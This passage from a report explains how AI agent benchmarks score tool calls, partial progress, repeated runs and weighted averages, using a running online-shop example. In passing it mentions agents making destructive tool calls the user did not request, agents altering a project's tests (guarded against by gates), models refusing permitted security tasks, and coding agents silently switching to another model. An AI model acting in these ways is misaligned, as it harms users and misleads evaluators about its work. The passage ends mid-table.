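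A pass rate of 60 per cent thus includes some tasks that the agent rightly abandoned, and a win rate of 60 per cent depends on the opponent. The agent in the shop example would probably beat one that did nothing and lose to one that got the postcode right. It would pass or fail depending on whether the judge noticed the wrong postcode.

The meaning of "success" also varies. For RestBench, another tool-use benchmark, *Tool Learning in the Wild* defines the success rate as the share of tasks in which the agent correctly called all the required tools. On FlowBench, calling all the required tools would count as 100 per cent recall, which Xiao and colleagues report separately from success.

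T-Eval, by Zehui Chen and colleagues, breaks tool use into six abilities: following a required format, planning, reasoning about the next step, choosing a tool, filling in its parameters and reviewing the result. It tests each ability separately and, like FlowBench's turn-level test, gives the agent the correct earlier steps. For planning, it pairs the agent's steps with the reference steps by similarity of meaning and computes an F1 score from the matched pairs in the right order. The address change in the shop example would earn credit for the choice of tool and lose some for the parameters, whereas FlowBench gives it none.

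Scores also depend on how the benchmark groups steps. According to *Agent-Reflex* (2026), ACEBench reports accuracy per step and per turn, and gives credit for a turn only if every call in it is correct. A turn with four correct calls out of five would score 80 per cent by step and 0 by turn.

### The action reward on τ²-bench

In τ-bench, by Yao and colleagues, a read call affects the reward only through the changes and answers it leads to. Some users of its successor, τ²-bench, also report a measure based on calls. *Reinforcing Real-world Service Agents* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) defines an "action reward" as the proportion of expected actions that the agent carried out, where expected actions include both mandatory steps and merely optimal ones. This is a form of recall, so extra calls should not reduce it.

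The reported figures are not proportions, however. They range from 152 to 355 in the retail domain and from 60 to 75 in the airline domain. They may be totals over all tasks, but the definition doesn't mention a total. A reader would need to know the number of expected actions in each domain to compare the retail figures with the airline figures, or either with an action reward from another paper.

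### What each approach misses

Matching against a reference path can penalize competent agents, because they often take different routes. The person who wrote the reference solution may have opened order A before order B for no particular reason. An agent that checks an order again before changing it is being careful, but that check counts as an error in FlowBench's precision metric. Strict matching also rewards an agent for resembling the reference solution, which may be wasteful or wrong.

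Comparing outcomes avoids this problem but can't distinguish a careful run from a reckless one. Kovalenko and Redchych measured how much this matters on the Berkeley leaderboard. They ran all 128 functions in the simulated services to find which ones change something. Two people and two language models then labeled which changes were destructive, such as deleting a file, sending a message or spending money. Finally, they replayed the logged conversations of 11 open models and failed any that contained a destructive call the user hadn't requested or certain other faults.

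The leading model lost 14.5 points to extra calls. Unnecessary steps made up 2 to 28 per cent of the text the models had to process, which users pay for. The ranking hardly changed, with a correlation of 0.98 between the old and new orders. Readers who only want to know which model is best can probably ignore the extra calls, at least for these models, but the calls matter to anyone estimating how often a model would do its job without damage.

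Several benchmarks combine the two approaches. *ToolTalk* (2023), a test of tool use in conversation, counts a conversation as successful if the agent made every reference call and took no incorrect action. Unnecessary calls do not by themselves cause a failure, but they lower precision, which *ToolTalk* reports separately as a measure of efficiency. ST-WebAgentBench, as Kovalenko and Redchych describe it, gives credit for a completed web task only if the agent also followed the policies, including those on user consent.

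An LLM judge can make a similar distinction without a list of permitted calls. *UniACE* (2026) uses one to regrade the Berkeley leaderboard's file-system conversations, which adds another score for the same conversations. The judge's instructions require all critical operations on the correct files but allow extra commands for looking around and parameters that are equivalent in meaning. A judge that applied these instructions correctly would accept the repeated read and still mark the postcode as an error.

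### Whether tool-call scores predict success

There appears to be no dedicated study of how well tool-call F1 predicts task success, but several papers report both kinds of score for the same agents. Their figures suggest that recall is a better guide than precision. In *ToolTalk*, the results for three combinations of model and difficulty were:

| Model and tasks | Precision | Recall | Success rate |
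|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, easy | 69.2% | 96.4% | 92.8% |
| GPT-3.5, easy | 42.4% | 89.3% | 85.7% |
| GPT-3.5, hard | 54.6% | 69.7% | 26.0% |

GPT-3.5 had higher precision on the hard tasks than on the easy ones, but its success rate was 60 points lower. Its recall was also lower on the hard tasks. Recall and success fell together partly because of how success is defined, since a conversation can succeed only if its recall is complete.

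FlowBench computes F1 by matching tool calls and uses an LLM judge to decide success separately. F1 and success rate have a correlation of about 0.8 across the 12 combinations of model and workflow format in the session-level test with a known scenario. Much of this correlation comes from the large difference between GPT-3.5-Turbo and the two stronger models, so F1 is less useful for choosing between similar agents. GPT-4o had its best F1 with flowcharts (78.3) but its best success rate with workflows written as code (43.2 per cent, against 42.7 with flowcharts). For GPT-4-Turbo, plain text gave the lowest F1 of the three formats but the highest success rate.

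Gao and colleagues tested six models. In retail, the models ranked in the same order by action reward as by success, but in airline they did not. Two models had the same airline action reward of 75 but succeeded on 16 and 28 per cent of the tasks, and a model with an action reward of 65 succeeded on 24 per cent. The airline tasks include many requests that the agent should refuse, so carrying out the expected actions may be a smaller part of getting them right. With only 50 tasks, chance may also have affected the results.

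*The Tool Decathlon* (2025) looked at a simpler signal, how often calls fail because the tool doesn't exist or returns an error. For most models, runs with more of these errors succeeded less often, and the effect was strongest for GPT-5. These errors are easy to count on any benchmark because counting them requires no reference solution. The count would miss the wrong postcode in the shop example because the shop's software accepted it.

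## How benchmarks measure partial progress

A progress measure gives an agent credit for completing part of a task, usually as a score between 0 and 1. Benchmarks differ on what counts as a part, how much credit each part gets, and whether an unfinished task gets any. The run in the online shop example can therefore score from 0 to more than 80 per cent, and under one benchmark's rule it counts as a success.

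### What a pass/fail mark leaves out

*OSWorld 2.0* (2026) reports a partial score beside its completion rate, because a pass/fail mark doesn't show how far an agent got. It has 108 computer tasks, such as filing an expense claim from receipts and emails, and the median task takes a skilled person about 1.6 hours. The tasks average 27 checkpoints each. The best agent in June 2026, based on Claude Opus 4.8, completed 20.6 per cent of the tasks but had a partial score of 54.8 per cent. On the longest tasks, completion fell to nearly zero while partial scores stayed high.

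Success rates are also a poor guide to which agent is better when nearly all runs fail. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh et al., 2026) tested seven models on 100 software changes selected for difficulty. Four of the models earned full credit on only 1.0 to 3.8 per cent of runs. With partial credit, the same four scored between 32.2 and 40.0 per cent, and Gemini 3.8 Flash was clearly ahead of the other three.

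### Shares of goals and subgoals

The simplest progress measures divide a task into parts and report the share completed. In AgentBench, for example, "game progress" is the share of a puzzle's plot points that the agent has guessed. Even with this partial credit, the models Liu and colleagues tested averaged only 3.5 per cent on the puzzles.

In FlowBench, Xiao and colleagues define "task progress" as the share of goals that an LLM judge finds achieved. These goals are what the user wanted from the conversation, so looking up an order doesn't count as progress by itself. *Talk, Evaluate, Diagnose* (2026) also has an LLM judge count subgoals, but these can include tool calls and intermediate states.

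Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *AgentBoard*, introduced a "progress rate" that gives credit for steps along the way. It covers nine environments, including household chores, text adventures, websites and spreadsheets. For tasks with subgoals, the progress rate after t steps is

r_t = max over i ≤ t of (1/K) Σ f(s_i, g_k)

Here K is the number of subgoals, s_i is the state after step i, and f equals 1 if that state matches subgoal g_k and 0 otherwise. For the task of putting a clean egg in the microwave, the subgoals are to open the fridge, take out the egg, clean it and put it in the microwave. Opening the fridge raises the progress rate from 0 to 0.25. If a program can compare the current state directly with the goal state, as with a spreadsheet, f instead measures how similar the two are, for example by the share of matching cells.

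The "max" in the formula means the progress rate never falls. An agent that fills in a spreadsheet correctly and then erases it keeps its credit. *OSWorld 2.0* checks only the final state, so the same agent would lose credit there.

Ma and colleagues wrote the subgoals by hand and checked them in three rounds. In the second round, inspectors found errors in 25 per cent of the text adventures and 10 per cent of the household tasks they sampled, and the team corrected these and similar cases. The method requires each task to have a single set of subgoals, so the researchers narrowed tasks that allowed several, for example by changing "vaporize liquid" to "vaporize liquid with a stove". They made such changes to less than 5 per cent of all tasks, but to 40 per cent of those in ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory.

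To test the measure, four of the researchers rated the progress in 60 trajectories for each of eight environments, without seeing the automatic scores. The correlation between their ratings and the progress rate was above 0.95 in every environment. This is good evidence that the measure matches people's sense of how far an agent got, although the raters belonged to the team that designed it. The test did not assess whether the partial work would have been useful.

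The results also show that models can rank differently on progress and success. On database-query tasks, CodeLlama-34b had a progress rate of 60.0 per cent and a success rate of 13.3 per cent, while the smaller CodeLlama-13b had rates of 52.5 and 25.0 per cent. Ma and colleagues explain that the larger model often failed to issue the "finish" command when using tools. A user who wants an answer would prefer the smaller model, but a developer who can fix the missing command might prefer the larger one.

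Progress rates aren't comparable between environments either, even within AgentBoard. GPT-4 had a progress rate of 65.5 per cent on household chores and completed 43.3 per cent of the tasks. Llama2-13b, the weakest model overall, had a similar progress rate of 63.5 per cent on web shopping but completed only 10.8 per cent of the tasks. The shopping measure averages scores for the search results, the product page and the order, and it gives credit for products that match only some of what the customer asked for. An agent can score well with a reasonable search and a nearly suitable product.

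### Bonuses and pass marks

Some benchmarks reserve part of the credit for finishing. Xu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *TheAgentCompany*, built a simulated software company with 175 tasks, each divided into checkpoints worth different numbers of points. The score for a task is

S = 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × S_full

A task's score is 0.5 × (points earned / total points) + 0.5 × S_full, where S_full is 1 if the agent passed every checkpoint and 0 otherwise. In one task, the agent has to reorganise a project's schedule, notify colleagues, measure how much of the code its tests cover, write a report and revise it after feedback. An agent that earned four of the eight points would score 0.5 × 4/8 = 25 per cent. An agent that misses any checkpoint scores below 50 per cent, while one that passes them all scores 100 per cent.

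Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model in the study, completed 30.3 per cent of the tasks and had an average score of 39.3 per cent. That score is the average of the completion rate and the share of points earned, so the share of points must have been about 48 per cent. The same runs could therefore be reported as 30, 39 or 48 per cent.

Other benchmarks turn partial credit back into a pass or fail. *AgencyBench* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) grades 138 tasks, such as adding features to a board game, against a list of criteria. A script or an LLM judge gives each result a score from 0 to 10, and the agent passes if it reaches 60 per cent. If it falls short, a second model gives it feedback on which criteria it failed and why, and the agent tries again. AgencyBench's "pass@k" is the share of tasks that reach 60 per cent within k rounds of this feedback. Elsewhere, pass@k usually refers to k separate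 runs without feedback.

AgencyBench also reports the average score, which can rank agents differently from the pass rate. An agent that met 60 per cent of the criteria on every task would pass every task and average 60 per cent. An agent that met all the criteria on half the tasks and half the criteria on the rest would average 75 per cent but pass only half the tasks.

*Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) similarly reports the average task score and the share of tasks whose score reaches a threshold. Each task's score is a weighted average over its subtasks. The weights are equal by default, but the final goal sometimes has a higher one.

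### The example run under different progress rules

In the shop example, the agent met three of the customer's four goals and failed only on the address change.

| Rule | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Share of goals, as in FlowBench's task progress | 3/4 | 75% |
| All goals, as in FlowBench's success rate | 3 of 4 | Fail |
| At least 60 per cent of criteria, as in AgencyBench | 75% ≥ 60% | Pass |
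| TheAgentCompany's formula, with one point per goal | 0.5 × 3/4 + 0.5 × 0 | 37.5% |
| Share of subgoals, as in AgentBoard's tool tasks | 4/5 | 80% |

The last row follows AgentBoard, which treats the result of each reference call as a subgoal. The shop's reference solution has five calls, and the agent got the right result from four of them. The two facts the customer asked for don't count toward this score.

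If an agent produced a run like this on every task in a 100-task benchmark, sending every parcel to the wrong postcode, its headline score could be 0, 37.5, 75, 80 or 100 per cent, depending on the metric.

### Three measures with three winners

The choice of measure can also change the result of an experiment. Xiao and colleagues wanted to know whether agents follow a workflow better as plain text, as code or as a flowchart. These are their 2024 results for GPT-4o in full conversations, when it knew the scenario in advance:

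| Workflow format | Success rate | Task progress | Tool-call F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No workflow | 35.1% | 77.5% | 69.0% |
| Text | 41.7% | **83.4%** | 77.2% |
| Code | **43.2%** | 83.1% | 75.0% |
| Flowchart | 42.7% | 82.2% | **78.3%** |

A different format scores highest on each measure, but the three formats differ by only 1.5 points on success, 1.2 on progress and 3.3 on F1. FlowBench has 536 reference conversations in total, so a success rate of about 43 per cent has a standard error of at least 2 points, and chance could easily account for the order of the formats. GPT-4o scores at least 4.7 points higher with a workflow than without one on all three measures.

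Success rate and task progress diverge more between models. GPT-3.5-Turbo with a text workflow succeeded slightly more often (37.0 per cent) than GPT-4o without a workflow (35.1 per cent), but its task progress was almost 8 points lower, at 69.7 per cent. GPT-3.5-Turbo seems to have missed more goals in the conversations it failed, a difference that success rate does not capture.

### Unequal subgoals

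The share of subgoals an agent completes is easy to misread because subgoals are rarely equally difficult. ScienceWorld originally gave almost all its credit to a few steps and only about one point out of 100 to others, such as reaching the room with the orange juice when the task is to freeze it. Ma and colleagues found that this understated progress, so they wrote new subgoals with equal weights. For the orange juice task, the subgoals are to enter the kitchen, open the freezer, open the fridge, measure the temperature and obtain solid juice. An agent that enters the kitchen and opens the freezer and fridge now scores 60 per cent, though it hasn't yet done anything to the juice.

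Unequal weights can help, but someone has to choose them. In one of TheAgentCompany's tasks, downloading a program's source code is worth one point, building the program three, and running it as a server two. Building gets the most because the agent has to work out a change to a configuration file. Xu and colleagues had someone who had not written the tasks check the points for consistency. Still, another team could reasonably give the most points to the running server, which is what the user asked for.

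A benchmark's developers also choose the number of subgoals. The *Xiaomi-GUI-0 Technical Report* (2026), on a phone-app agent, describes three to six equally weighted subgoals per task. The tasks in *ExpertCrowd-SWE* have between one and 26 criteria. In the shop example, a developer who treated the two facts as a single goal would give the agent 2/3, or 67 per cent. Another who split the address into street, town and postcode would give it 5/6, or 83 per cent.

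Even with a fixed list of checks, an agent's score depends on how the checks are averaged. *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026), a test of web agents that organise and present what they find, groups its checks into checkpoints and reports a success rate and three partial scores. The strictest partial score counts only checkpoints with every check correct. A looser one averages the share of correct checks in each checkpoint. An agent that passes the only check in one checkpoint and three of the four in another would score 50 per cent on the strict measure and 87.5 per cent on the looser one, while passing 80 per cent of all checks.

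*Grounded Checklist Partial Credit for Agent Skill Trajectories* (2026) makes the choice of which parts of a task to score more systematic. People write general rules, and a language model applies them to each task's instructions and official grader to produce a checklist. The model isn't given any agent's run or the reference solution, so it can't adapt the checklist to favour a particular agent. Different rules would still produce different checklists and scores.

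### When half a task is worth nothing

Giving partial credit assumes that partial work has some value. *Beyond pass@1* (2026), which proposes weighting subtasks by how critical they are, recommends its measure for tasks "where partial completion is possible and valuable". Many agent tasks don't meet this condition. A half-completed bank transfer is useless, and a partly migrated database may be worse than one that was never migrated.

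Scoring an agent by the share of goals it meets can also give a harmful mistake the same score as an omission. An agent that did not change the address on order B, and told the customer so, would score 75 per cent, the same as the agent that entered a wrong postcode. But the first agent's customer would know that the address still needed changing.

Several benchmarks add rules for such cases. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE*, the engineer who writes a task can mark essential criteria as blockers and add gates. Failing a blocker caps the score below full credit, for example at 60 per cent. Failing a gate, such as a requirement to leave the project's own tests untouched, reduces the score to 0. The shop run's score would fall from 75 to 60 per cent if the correct address were a blocker with that cap, and to 0 if a gate prohibited wrong changes to an order.

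Vrdoljak and colleagues also guard against giving agents credit for doing nothing. They accept a task only if its grader gives the reference solution full marks and fails the untouched code on every criterion. The do-nothing agent that scored 38 per cent on τ-bench's airline tasks would therefore score 0 on their tasks.

The Xiaomi report lists veto conditions for each task, such as sending a message to the wrong person. *PPT-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of PowerPoint editing, distinguishes critical from non-critical checkpoints. In one attempt, the agent added a required circle to a slide but put it in the wrong place and didn't update the rest of the diagram. This attempt would score 0 under the rule used by Mind2Web 2, an earlier benchmark, but it gets partial credit under PPT-Eval's rule. *PPT-Eval* describes partial credit as closer to an intuitive judgment of how much the agent completed,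 though a user who needs a finished slide might prefer the stricter score.

### Credit for beating the reference

The measures described so far stop at 100 per cent, so an agent that improves on the reference solution gets no more credit than one that matches it. Dong, Zhan and Hu (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Stop Ranking Before They Run Out of Tasks*, argue that benchmarks stop distinguishing between the best models partly because of this cap and partly because a single pass or fail carries too little information. They rescored published runs from eight benchmarks to measure both effects.

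Three of the benchmarks, SWE-bench Verified, Terminal-Bench 2.0 and OSWorld-Verified, have pass/fail leaderboards. Dong and colleagues sorted the top ten agents on each into tiers, starting a new tier whenever an agent did significantly worse than the leader of the current one. The top ten formed one tier on SWE-bench Verified, one on Terminal-Bench 2.0 and two on OSWorld-Verified.

On SWE-bench Verified, 3.6 percentage points separated first place from tenth, while stricter tests rejected 17.7 per cent of the median agent's passing patches. Removing the rejected patches from the scores of the top 30 agents reversed the order of eight of the 18 neighbouring pairs with different scores. Removing the same share of passes at random reversed about as many, so the original order of neighbours was mostly noise. The benchmark still had difficult tasks, since 9 per cent of its tasks had not been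 solved by any of the top ten agents.

The other five benchmarks produce a quantity for each run, such as a contest score or a speedup. Dong and colleagues scored these runs in three ways. The first was pass/fail, usually against a human or expert reference, the second gave partial credit up to the reference, and the third also gave credit beyond it. The table shows how many tiers the top ten formed under each method, with more tiers meaning a finer ranking.

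| Benchmark | Runs that beat the reference | Official score | Pass/fail | Credit up to the reference | Credit beyond the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALE-Bench (programming contests) | 47.8% | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| SWE-fficiency (speeding up real software; seven models) | 36.3% | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| AlgoTune (speeding up numerical programs) | 70.6% | 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| METR's software tasks | 3.7% | Same as pass/fail | 3 | 3 | Not available |
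| MLE-bench (machine-learning competitions) | 10.8% | Same as pass/fail | 4 | 3 | 3 |

ALE-Bench provides the strongest case for giving credit to results that beat the reference. When the pass mark was the median human contestant's score, five models passed 39 of the 40 contests, and the top ten models could not be told apart. Partial credit for scores below the median made no difference, because nearly all of the best models had reached it. Giving extra credit for scores above the median restored the three tiers.

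On SWE-fficiency, by contrast, partial credit for results below the reference helped most, and on MLE-bench plain pass/fail gave the finest ranking. Checkpoints therefore help when agents rarely finish, as in *OSWorld 2.0*, and credit for beating the reference helps when they nearly always do.

Any single pass mark separates only agents whose ability is close to it. When Dong and colleagues tried a harder pass mark on ALE-Bench, requiring agents to match the contest winner, the top ten of the newer models split into two tiers, but 89 per cent of the models released before 2026 scored 0 on every task.

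Their proposed score is a clipped log-ratio:

s = G × min(3, max(0, log(J / J_base) / log(J_ref / J_base)))

J is the measured quantity, J_base is a baseline result and J_ref is the reference result. G is 1 if the agent's work passes a basic acceptance test and 0 otherwise. Suppose a program takes 80 seconds and an expert has reduced this to 20. An agent that reaches 40 seconds scores 0.5, because it has halved the time once and the expert halved it twice. An agent that reaches 20 seconds scores 1, and one that reaches 5 seconds scores 2.

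The logarithm follows from two requirements. The score should not depend on the unit of J, so it must be a function f of the ratio x = J / J_base. The scores of successive improvements should also add up, so f(xy) = f(x) + f(y). The only continuous functions with this property are multiples of log x. Dividing by log(J_ref / J_base) then gives the reference a score of 1.

The limit of 3 is a convention that stops any one task from dominating the average. In one SWE-fficiency task, the expert made the program only 1.001 times faster, and without a limit this task would have made up a third of the total score. For quantities with no natural zero, including many competition metrics, Dong and colleagues use a linear score with the same limits.

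Another proposal is to use dated anchors, which means fixing the baseline and the reference and recording the date, so that later versions of a benchmark can keep the same scale. Because running times depend on the computer, evaluators rerun the baseline and reference programs on the machine that runs the agents. In a test on ALE-Bench, rerunning three reference agents was enough to link an older half of the benchmark to a harder new half, with accuracy within 1 to 3 points of that achieved by rerunning every old model.

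Some pass/fail benchmarks measure a quantity that could show partial progress, then discard it. One Terminal-Bench task asks the agent to speed up a database query, and the test times the result only to check whether it is below a threshold. Dong and colleagues reran 13 such tasks with four models and kept the measurements. Three of the models were tied on pass/fail. On a task about optimising an investment portfolio, all runs by these three passed, but Claude Opus 5 made the program 10.9 times faster, while the other two made it only 1.3 times faster. The evidence for a different overall ranking was weaker. The measurements separated only one of the three tied pairs, and that difference disappeared when the researchers looked only at passing runs.

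The method doesn't work for tasks that yield no quantity, and these are common. Only 18 of Terminal-Bench 2.0's 89 tasks compare a quantity with a threshold. Dong and colleagues found no tasks with such a comparison in samples of 30 from SWE-bench Verified, 30 from OSWorld-Verified and 20 from τ²-bench, though samples this small could miss them even if they made up as much as 10 or 15 per cent of a benchmark. Dong and colleagues also exclude work that graders assess against a list of criteria, as in GDPval, a benchmark of professional documents and other deliverables. A developer can sometimes rewrite a task around a quantity, as in SWE-fficiency, where agents must make software faster instead of repairing it.

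The shop example has no obvious quantity of this kind, because the new address is either right or wrong, and no agent can change it more correctly than the reference solution does. A benchmark could measure how quickly the agent finishes or how few messages it sends, but these measure efficiency, and an agent could do well on both while entering the wrong postcode.

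## How runs and tasks are combined into one score

A benchmark's headline score usually combines several runs of each task, many tasks and sometimes several environments. With the same runs and grades, a different rule for combining them can change a score by tens of points or reverse the ranking of two models.

### Repeated runs of one task

Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, so an agent can pass a task in one run and fail it in the next. On τ-bench, a second model plays the customer, which adds to the variation. Yao and colleagues keep the customer's instructions and the database's behaviour fixed, so the differences between runs come only from what the two models write.

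Researchers often summarise repeated runs with pass@k or pass^k. The chance that at least one of k runs succeeds, pass@k, comes from code generation, where a developer can test several attempts and keep one that works. τ-bench's own metric, pass^k, is the chance that all k runs succeed. If an agent attempts a task n times and succeeds c times, the estimates are

pass^k = mean over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

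pass@k = 1 − mean over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction in the pass^k formula is the share of those choices that contain only successes, and the fraction in the pass@k formula is the share that contain only failures.

Suppose an agent attempts the online shop task eight times and gets everything right, including the postcode, in six of them. Of the 70 possible sets of four runs, 15 contain only successes, so pass^4 is 15/70, or 21.4 per cent. Only two runs failed, so every set of four contains at least one success, and pass@4 is 100 per cent.

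| k | pass^k | pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 53.6% | 96.4% |
| 4 | 21.4% | 100.0% |
| 8 | 0.0% | 100.0% |

The 75 per cent is the chance that one customer with this request gets the right result, and the 21.4 per cent is the chance that four such customers in a row all do. A pass@4 of 100 per cent would be useful to a developer who can check four attempts and discard the bad ones, but a shop can send a parcel to only one address.

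An easier way to estimate pass^4 is to raise the success rate to the fourth power, which gives 0.75^4 = 31.6 per cent. That estimate is too high on average, because a lucky set of runs raises the fourth power by more than an equally unlucky set lowers it. The formulas above avoid this bias, but eight runs are still a small sample. The estimated pass@4 is 100 per cent, yet an agent with a true success rate of 75 per cent would fail all four runs in about one of every 256 sets of four.

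Over a whole benchmark, pass^k also depends on how an agent's failures are spread across the tasks. Suppose a consistent agent always passes half the tasks and always fails the rest, while an erratic agent has a 50 per cent chance of passing each task. Both have a pass^1 of 50 per cent. The consistent agent has a pass^8 and a pass@8 of 50 per cent, but the erratic agent has a pass^8 of 0.4 per cent and a pass@8 of 99.6 per cent.

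GPT-4o's results from 2024 fall between these extremes. On the retail tasks, it succeeded in about 61 per cent of single runs, and its pass^8 was about 25 per cent. If every task had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been about 2 per cent, so it must have been much more reliable on some tasks than on others.

τ-bench reports pass^1 by default. This is the same as pass@1, the average success rate, so readers can't tell from the label "pass@1" how many times the evaluators ran each task.

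### Averages of several attempts

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models independently, runs each task three times for its ranking of coding agents. According to its *Coding Agent Index Methodology*, it averages the three scores for each task and then averages across tasks. An agent that passes a task in two of the three attempts gets 66.7 per cent for that task. Its pass@3 would be 100 per cent and its pass^3 would be 0, so a score described only as "three attempts per task" could be any of these three figures.

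Averaging three attempts estimates the same quantity as a single run, but with less noise. The average doesn't show how consistent the agent is, and repeated attempts can't replace additional tasks. If an agent always passes some tasks and always fails the others, repeating them gives no new information about how it would do on different tasks. Three attempts are too few to estimate pass^8, which needs at least eight runs per task.

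Evaluators differ in how many attempts they average and which settings they report. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1* page, scores on this benchmark of software changes are averages over five attempts. Epoch AI shows each model's result at the reasoning effort that worked best, while Artificial Analysis lists each reasoning setting as a separate entry. Picking the best of several settings tends to raise a score, partly because the highest of several noisy results is more likely than the others to have been lucky.

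In AgentBench, Liu and colleagues avoid most of the randomness, instead of averaging over it, by setting the models' temperature to 0. A model then chooses the most probable next word each time. This makes the results easier to reproduce, but the scores don't measure how much an agent's behaviour would vary in ordinary use.

Evaluators must also decide how to score attempts that never finish. In the Coding Agent Index, Artificial Analysis gives a 0 to any attempt that crashes or runs out of time. The tasks include security work, such as finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, which models and their providers often refuse to do. If the provider's safety system stops an attempt, Artificial Analysis runs it again up to ten times and gives a 0 only if the system stops every one. If the model itself refuses and ends the attempt, the attempt scores 0 and is not rerun.

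When a model refuses a request, some coding agents switch to another model, often a less capable one. Artificial Analysis scores the finished attempt as usual, so an agent's result can include work by a model other than the one listed for it.

Leaving refused attempts out of the average gives a higher score than counting them as failures. Suppose an agent makes 100 attempts, passes 57 and refuses five. It scores 57 per cent if refusals count as failures and 60 per cent if they are left out. Artificial Analysis publishes the share of attempts that were blocked. Refusals can lower a score by no more than that share, so a blocked rate of 2 per cent means a loss of at most 2 points.

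### Averages over tasks and over groups of tasks

When a benchmark has several groups of tasks, an overall average can weight each task equally or each group equally. The choice affects a well-known claim in the τ-bench abstract, where Yao and colleagues write that agents like GPT-4o succeed on less than 50 per cent of the tasks. GPT-4o passed about 61 per cent of the 115 retail tasks and about 35 per cent of the 50 airline tasks. Weighting the two domains equally gives an average of 48 per cent, but weighting all 165 tasks equally gives about 53 per cent.

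Both figures are reasonable. Averaging over domains stops retail from dominating just because it has more tasks, but only the average over tasks matches the words "per cent of the tasks".

Such differences can go unnoticed within a single column of a table. For ACEBench, *Agent-Reflex* reports an official average alongside the per-step and per-turn scores. For 15 of the 16 models and methods, the average fits weights of 40 per cent for the step score and 60 per cent for the turn score. The exception is EnvScaler-8B, whose average of 72.5 is the plain mean of its scores, 85.0 and 60.0. With the same weights as the others, it would score 70.0 and fall behind Agent-World-8B, at 72.0.

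### AgentBench's overall score

Combining environments is harder when their scores are in different units. AgentBench's eight environments use five metrics. Liu and colleagues tested 27 models, which averaged 30.7 on web shopping but only 3.5 on the lateral thinking puzzles. They found that environments with generally high scores dominate a plain average.

Liu and colleagues therefore divide a model's score in each environment by the average of the 27 models, then take the mean of the eight results:

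overall score = (1/8) Σ (model's score in environment i / average score in environment i)

An overall score of 1 corresponds to an average model from the 2023 test. GPT-4 had the highest score, 4.01, which follows from the published results:

| Environment | GPT-4 | Average of 27 models | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating system | 42.4 | 10.8 | 3.93 |
| Database | 32.0 | 13.0 | 2.46 |
| Knowledge graph | 58.8 | 13.9 | 4.23 |
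| Digital card game | 74.5 | 12.0 | 6.21 |
| Lateral thinking puzzles | 16.6 | 3.5 | 4.74 |
| Household | 78.0 | 13.0 | 6.00 |
| Web shopping | 61.1 | 30.7 | 1.99 |
| Web browsing | 29.0 | 11.6 | 2.50 |
| **Mean** | | | **4.01** |

The division removes the units and also determines how much a point in each environment adds to the overall score. One more point on the puzzles adds as much as 8.8 more points on web shopping would (30.7 / 3.5), so GPT-4's puzzle score of 16.6 contributes more than twice as much as its shopping score of 61.1.

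This weighting can reverse the order of two models. Openchat-13b beats llama-2-70b by 11.9 to 9.8 on the plain average of the eight environments, but loses by 0.70 to 0.78 on the official score. Openchat-13b is far ahead on web shopping, 46.9 to 5.6, while llama-2-70b leads on the card game, 21.3 to 0.1. The shopping lead is about twice as large in points, but the card-game lead counts for more in the official score because shopping scores were generally high and card-game scores were generally low.

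The number of tasks in each environment also affects how much each task counts, because each environment's average counts once. The test set has only 20 card games but 300 database tasks. Scoring full marks instead of none in one card game raises the overall score about 16 times as much as solving one more database task, so a few lucky games can noticeably change a model's result.

### How the pool of models sets the weights

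AgentBench's weights depend as much on the 27 models in the pool as on the tasks. An environment gets a high weight if those models did badly in it, whether because the task was difficult, the metric was strict or the models had trouble with the required format. On the database tasks, for example, 53.3 per cent of runs ended because the model's output broke the format rules, and the environment did not allow a retry.

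The pool contained eight commercial models and 19 open ones. A different mix would have produced different weights:

| Models in the pool | Average on puzzles | Average on web shopping | Shopping points worth one puzzle point |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 3.5 | 30.7 | 8.8 |
| The eight commercial models | 8.5 | 58.8 | 6.9 |
| The 19 open models | 1.3 | 18.9 | 14.4 |

The change would alter the ranking. Officially, codellama-34b is the best open model with a score of 0.96, just ahead of vicuna-13b with 0.93. If the weights came from the open models alone, vicuna-13b would lead by 2.03 to 1.94 from the same task results, because it is unusually good at the puzzles for an open model and the puzzles would count for more.

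Liu and colleagues fixed the weights after the 2023 test so that later studies could calculate comparable scores. Otherwise, adding a new model to the pool would change every older model's overall score. But the fixed weights still reflect what was hard for models in 2023. An agent with full marks on every task would score about 10.1, with more than a third of that coming from the puzzles and 4 per cent from web shopping. As agents approach full marks, the puzzles count for more of the total.

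Later AgentBench results don't always use this scale. Steel.dev's *AgentBench leaderboard*, which tracks a function-calling edition of the benchmark, gives averages as percentages, such as 58.9 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. That figure isn't comparable with GPT-4's 4.01.

### Changing weights on the Berkeley leaderboard

The developers of the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard choose the weights directly. The current version, V4, dates from July 2025, according to G-REPA's *Gorilla*, a copy of the project's code repository. EvalScope's *BFCL-v4* documentation gives the formula:

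overall = 40% agentic + 30% multi-turn + 10% live + 10% non-live + 10% hallucination

"Agentic" tasks cover web search and memory. "Live" and "non-live" tasks are single requests, and companies and other users contributed the live ones. The hallucination category contains the irrelevance requests, for which the model should make no call. The format sensitivity test has no weight in the formula.

In EvalScope's sample results for V3, the overall score is the plain average of the non-live, live and multi-turn scores, so single requests make up two thirds of the total. In V4 they make up 30 per cent, even with the hallucination category included.

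A model's score can drop sharply between versions for this reason alone. In EvalScope's samples, the model qwen-plus scored 70.3 per cent on V3 and 52.1 per cent on V4. Its scores in the categories shared by both versions were nearly the same, for example 38.3 and 37.5 per cent on multi-turn tasks. Most of the drop comes from the new agentic category, where it scored 35.8 per cent. The samples use only ten tasks of each type, so they are more useful for showing how the overall score is calculated than for judging the model's ability.

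The new weights can also change which model leads. *Agent-Reflex*, from October 2026, lists the category scores for two models from the same family, Qwen3-8B and the much larger Qwen3-235B:

| | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-235B |
|---|---|---|
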